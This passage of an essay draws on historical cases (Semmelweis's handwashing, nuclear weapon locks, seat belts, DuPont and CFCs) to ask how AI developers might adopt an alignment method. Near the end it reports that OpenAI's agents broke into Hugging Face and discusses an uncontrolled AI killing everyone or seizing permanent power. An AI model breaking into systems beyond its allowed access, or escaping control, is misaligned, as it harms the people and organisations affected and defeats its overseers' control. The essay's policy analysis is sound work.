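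The three-point seat belt spread more slowly than Volvo's *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* claims when it says that the belt could "very soon" be found in virtually every car worldwide. Volvo recalls that customers were sceptical at first because they had found older belts awkward and not very protective. Until 1967 it could not convince buyers that people in the back seat needed belts at all, since many thought only the front was dangerous. In the United States, carmakers had to fit seat belts to all new cars from the 1968 model year under a 1966 safety law, as Hanks (2016) notes in *U.S. Patent issued for three-point seatbelt*.

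In the early 1980s, some 15 years after the United States began requiring seat belts in new cars, only about one American driver in seven wore one. The government had required 1974 models to have a device that kept the car from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress abolished the requirement that same year.

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts worked better. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970. In Britain, about 40% of people in front seats wore belts before a law took effect in January 1983, and more than 90% did soon afterwards. New York passed the first such state law in the United States in 1984, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear belts. Surveys cannot fully separate the effect of the laws from that of publicity, but a gradual change in attitudes would not explain such a large and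 sudden increase in Britain.

Drivers who didn't wear seat belts knew that crashes happen, but they didn't expect one on this trip, and they were almost always right. A belt protects only someone who is wearing it, so drivers have to accept a small annoyance thousands of times, usually without any benefit. AI engineers would face a similar problem if they had to apply an alignment method to every internal model and nearly all of those models would have behaved well without it.

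### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s, replacing more dangerous ones such as ammonia. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

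*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont pledged in 1975 to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont also lobbied for a delay of two or three years and warned that the industries involved were worth $8 billion a year and employed 200,000 Americans. The pledge didn't define credible research, so DuPont kept the right to decide when the condition had been met. Ruthenis fears that AI companies would promise to use a solution when systems became threatening and then misjudge the moment, which fits DuPont's conduct from 1975 to 1988 fairly well.

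Consumers moved faster. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, other brands followed, and the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Smith (1998) estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. The company had been spending $3–4 million a year on research into substitutes, and by the end of the 1970s its scientists had identified several, but some were toxic and the others cost too much.

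In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, well below earlier estimates. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that customers would never choose a more expensive chemical while the old ones remained on sale. DuPont's scepticism had some scientific support at the time, but even if the company had been fully convinced of the danger, it would have struggled to sell the substitutes alone.

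British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 the company publicly supported an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required producers to halve their output by the end of the century.

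Early in 1988, DuPont told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within about a week the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. It later told Congress that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", on the basis of the science.

Maxwell and Briscoe think science is only part of the explanation. CFCs had become a poor business after the spray-can ban left the industry with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But that market would exist only if governments restricted the old chemicals everywhere. European producers could read the same research, yet they went on selling CFCs for spray cans and at first wanted limits loose enough for output to keep growing.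 This difference suggests that a company's commercial position influenced how much evidence it needed.

Smith dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, four decades before DuPont's conversion, so the popular explanation that the company wanted CFCs banned because its patents were about to run out is wrong. DuPont had also made only limited progress on substitutes by 1986, when many European producers suspected it had secretly perfected them. By Smith's account, its research spending on substitutes rose to the company's normal level only in 1988, after the treaty had assured DuPont of a market.

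Switching away from CFCs was easier than the industry had predicted. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If the chemical makes up 1% of the price and its replacement costs ten times as much, the refrigerator becomes 9% more expensive. Electronics companies didn't wait for DuPont's product, because they found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or skip the cleaning. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. A year later DuPont executives were urging the US government to speed up the phaseout, and the official deadline became the end of 1995.

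DuPont was still making some CFCs that year, and said the US government had asked it to. By 2018, the Montreal Protocol had halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Poorer countries had joined after richer ones set up a fund to help them pay for the change. Some of the first substitutes still harmed ozone a little and others were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later had to restrict those as well.

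### Disbelief, cost and lost performance

| Safeguard | From first use or discovery to general use | Main objection | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwashing | 1847 to about 1880 | Doctors doubted that they were spreading the disease | An explanation, and repeated success in surgery |
| Nuclear locks | About 1960 to 1977 | Commanders feared having weapons they could not fire | A president's order, and later a saving on crews |
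| Seat belts | 1959 to the 1980s or later | Drivers found belts a nuisance and did not expect to crash | Laws on fitting belts, then on wearing them |
| CFC substitutes | Late 1970s to about 1995 | Producers doubted the harm, and customers would not pay more | The ozone hole, a treaty, and a profitable new market |

Only the Viennese doctors seem to have refused a safeguard mainly because they didn't believe in it. It took so little money and effort that even a slight belief in it would have justified a trial. In the adoption rule from the race models, their *t* was close to zero, but so was their estimate of *p*. The blame that came with the method was a further deterrent, which the rule leaves out. An AI developer could face a similar deterrent if using the holder's method meant admitting that the models it had already released were unsafe.

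Lemnitzer, by contrast, accepted the danger but worried that a lock could slow down a legitimate order. More evidence about deranged officers or stolen bombs would not have satisfied him. He needed better communications or a lock that didn't cause delay. Developers who fear falling behind in a race have the same kind of objection, and the holder of the alignment method can answer it only by making the method faster or cheaper.

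DuPont's two motives are hard to separate. It demanded strong proof that CFCs were harmful while substitutes looked unprofitable, and weaker proof once substitutes promised to be more profitable than CFCs. DuPont's equivalent of an alignment tax was negative only because governments had barred every company from the cheaper option. A large AI company might likewise support an alignment mandate because it would profit from one, though this raises the problem of regulatory capture.

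The seat belt is the closest match to a free method that one company offers to a sceptical rival. Volvo gave its competitors a tested design at no charge, and using it would hardly have slowed their cars. Many still did not fit belts to every car until a law required it. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because carmakers knew that crashes killed people and mostly doubted that customers wanted belts. Semmelweis's colleagues were better examples of sceptics, but they were not his competitors. A sceptical AI developer would be indifferent to a free method, as the carmakers were, and would also doubt, as the doctors did, that there was anything to prevent.

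In an online discussion of AI policy, one participant took the long delay in using nuclear locks as a sign that governments might have to require developers to use an alignment solution. Another thought AI companies would be easier to persuade than a secretive military bureaucracy, because their staff want to make money and stay alive, and would gladly accept a proven way to build AGI safely. The four cases give some support to both views. DuPont eventually responded to profit faster than the missile force responded to orders. But doctors, drivers and missile crews also wanted to avoid disaster, and that was not enough to make them use the safeguards.

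### Why AI might be different

These four cases are famous because the delay was scandalous or the outcome inspiring. Safeguards that an industry adopted within a year, or that their inventors gave up on, rarely become well known. The four cases can show which obstacles are possible and what has sometimes removed them, but because of this selection they can't show how long adoption usually takes or how often it fails.

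Three of the harms also happened repeatedly and visibly. The first Viennese clinic lost about 28 patients a month for six years, and every country counted its road deaths. The ozone layer is invisible, but it thinned slowly enough for scientists to measure the loss and for governments to reverse it. A doctor who began washing his hands in 1880 was decades late but could still save the next patient. If the first uncontrolled AI killed everyone or took power permanently, developers who had waited for proof could no longer use the method to prevent it.

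Smaller AI failures might provide the warning in time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died, and the company changed some of its practices. But the Antarctic ozone hole persuaded people because it was a more severe form of the damage that the theory of ozone loss had predicted from CFCs. To be as persuasive, an AI incident would have to be as clearly connected to the larger danger, and a developer that trusts ordinary methods can treat each incident as a fault it has already repaired.

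The nuclear locks are the exception among the four, because no one had ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority when Kennedy signed his order. No one has since. Officials acted because they had seen a foreign pilot in an armed plane and heard an argument about what he could do. Even though the president could give orders to everyone who held the weapons, the work took about 15 years, and no one has that authority over the world's AI developers.
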